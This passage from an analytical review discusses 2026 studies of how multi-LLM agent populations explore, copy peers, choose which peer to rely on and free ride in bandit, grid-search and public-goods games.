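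- They compared populations at the number of tokens both happened to spend, not at a budget fixed in advance.
- Agents saw only their latest observation in full and could not revise the prompts that guided their decisions.
- All members of a population used the same model and drew their tasks from the same distribution.

### Copying without much regard to payoff

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) compares the language model GPT-OSS-120B with people. Sixteen agents spent 15 rounds searching a 101-by-101 grid for the square with the highest payoff, 100. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own total payoff, and it could see the past choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The data on people came from an earlier experiment (Mason and Watts, 2012) that used different payoff landscapes. He, Kuhlman and Deng also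 wrote statistical agents for comparison. These agents fit a model of the landscape to everything they have seen and use it to weigh expected payoff against uncertainty.

| | Moves close to a neighbour's last choice | Correlation of copying with payoff | Games in which someone found a payoff of at least 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 0.69 | not comparable |
| Language model | 77% | 0.25 | 25–54% |
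| Language model told to start at random | 86% | 0.42 | 62–76% |
| Statistical agents | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 91–99% |

The ranges in the last column cover landscapes of different difficulty and, for the statistical agents, two versions of their rule. The statistical agents copied about as often as the language model and did much better, so frequent copying alone does not explain the language model's worse results. He et al. interpret the weak correlation to mean that language models give too little weight to payoffs when they copy positions.

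How copying was measured may explain part of the result. Any move within a distance of 3 from a neighbour's last choice counted as copying. In 7,677 of 7,680 cases, the language-model agents started at the exact centre of the grid, so a small step from there in the second round counted as copying even if the agent had ignored its neighbours. A group that then settled together on a mediocre hill would appear to copy constantly while earning little.

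The shared starting point was itself a serious mistake. Adding one sentence to the prompt telling agents to choose their first square at random raised the average payoff by 9.44 points, while the choice among eight communication networks made a difference of less than 3 points. Starting at the centre doesn't serve an agent's own interest either. If its neighbours start there, it will learn that square's payoff from them anyway, so it can find out more by starting somewhere else.

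### Settling on one peer too soon

Language models can also be poor at deciding whom to rely on. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent assigned 50 simple sums, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The agent saw both peers' records and a note in its prompt that a peer with very few attempts might be underexplored. In 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to send nearly all the sums to one peer, often the worse one.

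In this setting, the mistake is understandable and does little harm. Even after 25 attempts by each peer, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of 0.14, which is larger than the true difference of 0.10. An agent that always used the worse peer would average five fewer correct answers out of 50 than one that always used the better peer. Qwen still often sent nearly everything to the worse peer when one was right 10% of the time and the other 50%, which is harder to excuse. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models but also often settled too soon.

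A further test separated knowing a good rule from being able to carry it out. The peers were now right 60% and 40% of the time. Choi and colleagues counted the runs in which Qwen sent most of the last ten sums to the worse peer:

| Help for the model | Runs that ended with the worse peer |
|---|---|
| None beyond the usual prompt | 50% |
| The upper confidence bound formula in the prompt | 23% |
| A calculator that supplied the scores | 0% |

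So Qwen could use the scores correctly but often failed when it had to calculate them.

Choi and colleagues found the same tendency in groups that answered questions together. In one task, ten agents each held a different text, and which agent held which text changed from question to question. The useful peer therefore kept changing, but agents often stuck with the same one. Although their prompts told them to balance exploration and exploitation, they did worse than agents that picked a peer at random.

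### Incentives or poor judgement

If agents explore too little because others will explore for them, better judgement won't help. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) studied games in which an agent's interests may or may not match its group's. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B played six games of 20 rounds, and the experimenters varied how many peers each agent could watch. Each agent saw its peers' past actions but not their payoffs.

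In a discovery game, an agent could take a safe reward of 10 or pay 8 to pull an arm of unknown value, which was worth 24. The group's total, with later rounds counting slightly less, was 1,823 when agents could not watch one another and 2,031 when everyone could watch everyone. The highest possible total is about 2,053.

In a public-goods game, each agent had 20 tokens per round. Every token it put into a shared pool returned 0.5 to itself and 5 to the group as a whole, so the agent earned more in that round by keeping it. The total fell from 9,299 without observation to 5,514 with full observation, which correspond to average contributions of about 13 and 6 tokens.

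The discovery game is a weak test of free riding, because exploring also benefits the explorer. The unknown arm brings 16 after its cost, so an agent that has tried it once has good reason to keep choosing it. According to Ilami and Heydari, all agents also learned the best reward found so far, whether or not they could watch other agents.

Although an agent's interest conflicts with the group's in the public-goods game, agents that could not watch anyone gave away most of their tokens, so they were not simply following their own interest. Ilami and Heydari found that agents moved their contributions towards those of the peers they could see, and that low contributions spread. Watching others could similarly discourage exploration when an agent loses more than it gains by exploring, even if no agent is deliberately free riding.

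Jha and colleagues' populations of agents also explored less when they could copy. The theory of free riding predicts this, but agents that copied without thinking ahead would also explore less, and several results suggest poor judgement rather than free riding.

If peers cannot reduce an agent's payoff, the agent can always ignore them and earn what it would earn alone. Agents that choose well should therefore not do worse than they would alone, although free riding can cancel the benefit of copying, as in Rogers' paradox. If GPT-OSS-20B's losses in the bandit are real, incentives cannot fully explain them.

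Some of the failures also occurred where free riding was impossible, because Ministral's solo agents had no peers and the agent that passed on sums was the only one making decisions. In both cases, outside intervention improved results without changing what the agents were rewarded for.

Agents in the bandit lost any tokens they didn't use, so they had no reason to raise their low reward per token by thinking less, as long as they could still complete a pull. An operator that pays for tokens would want them to use fewer, but their reward gave them no incentive to do so.

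The hand-written social agents are also an unfair standard for self-interested ones. They do well because they all follow a rule that keeps them exploring. A self-interested agent among them could leave most of the exploring to the others, as the results on free riding in bandits show. The hand-written agents' gain of 26 therefore shows that peers had useful information, but self-interested agents might not achieve it even with perfect judgement. Similarly, in *Group-Evolving Agents*, where sharing came with much higher scores, the system decided what agents shared.

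Giving every agent the average reward of its population would be one way to separate the two explanations. No agent would then have a reason to leave the search to others, so if agents still explored too little, poor judgement would be the likely cause. Jha and colleagues did not give their agents a joint reward.

### What stronger models might change

The main results of these four papers come from small or mid-sized models and from GPT-4 and GPT-5. More capable models should avoid some of the mistakes. An agent that can write and run code could calculate exploration scores for itself, giving it the help that Qwen got from the calculator. An agent that can predict where its peers will start could start somewhere else. In Anthropic's tests with private facts, Mythos 5 was far better than the other models at combining what different agents knew.

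A model that does well at a task alone, however, may still be poor at learning from others. Of the three models tested on the bandit task, GPT-OSS-20B earned the most without peers and was the only one whose total reward fell when it had peers. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but strong solo learners have less to gain from copying. The hand-written solo agents had almost found the best arm by round 100, so peers could add little by then. A fair test of stronger models would need tasks that they can't come close to solving alone.

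Better judgement could also make free riding worse. In the discovery game, a shrewd agent would try the unknown arm even if nobody else did, since it would risk one bad round for a possible gain in all the later ones. But in the public-goods game, a shrewd agent that cares only about its own reward would keep its tokens, unless it expected its peers to respond by contributing less. If all ten agents kept their tokens, the group's total would be about 2,570, less than half of what Qwen2.5-7B's agents earned with full observation.
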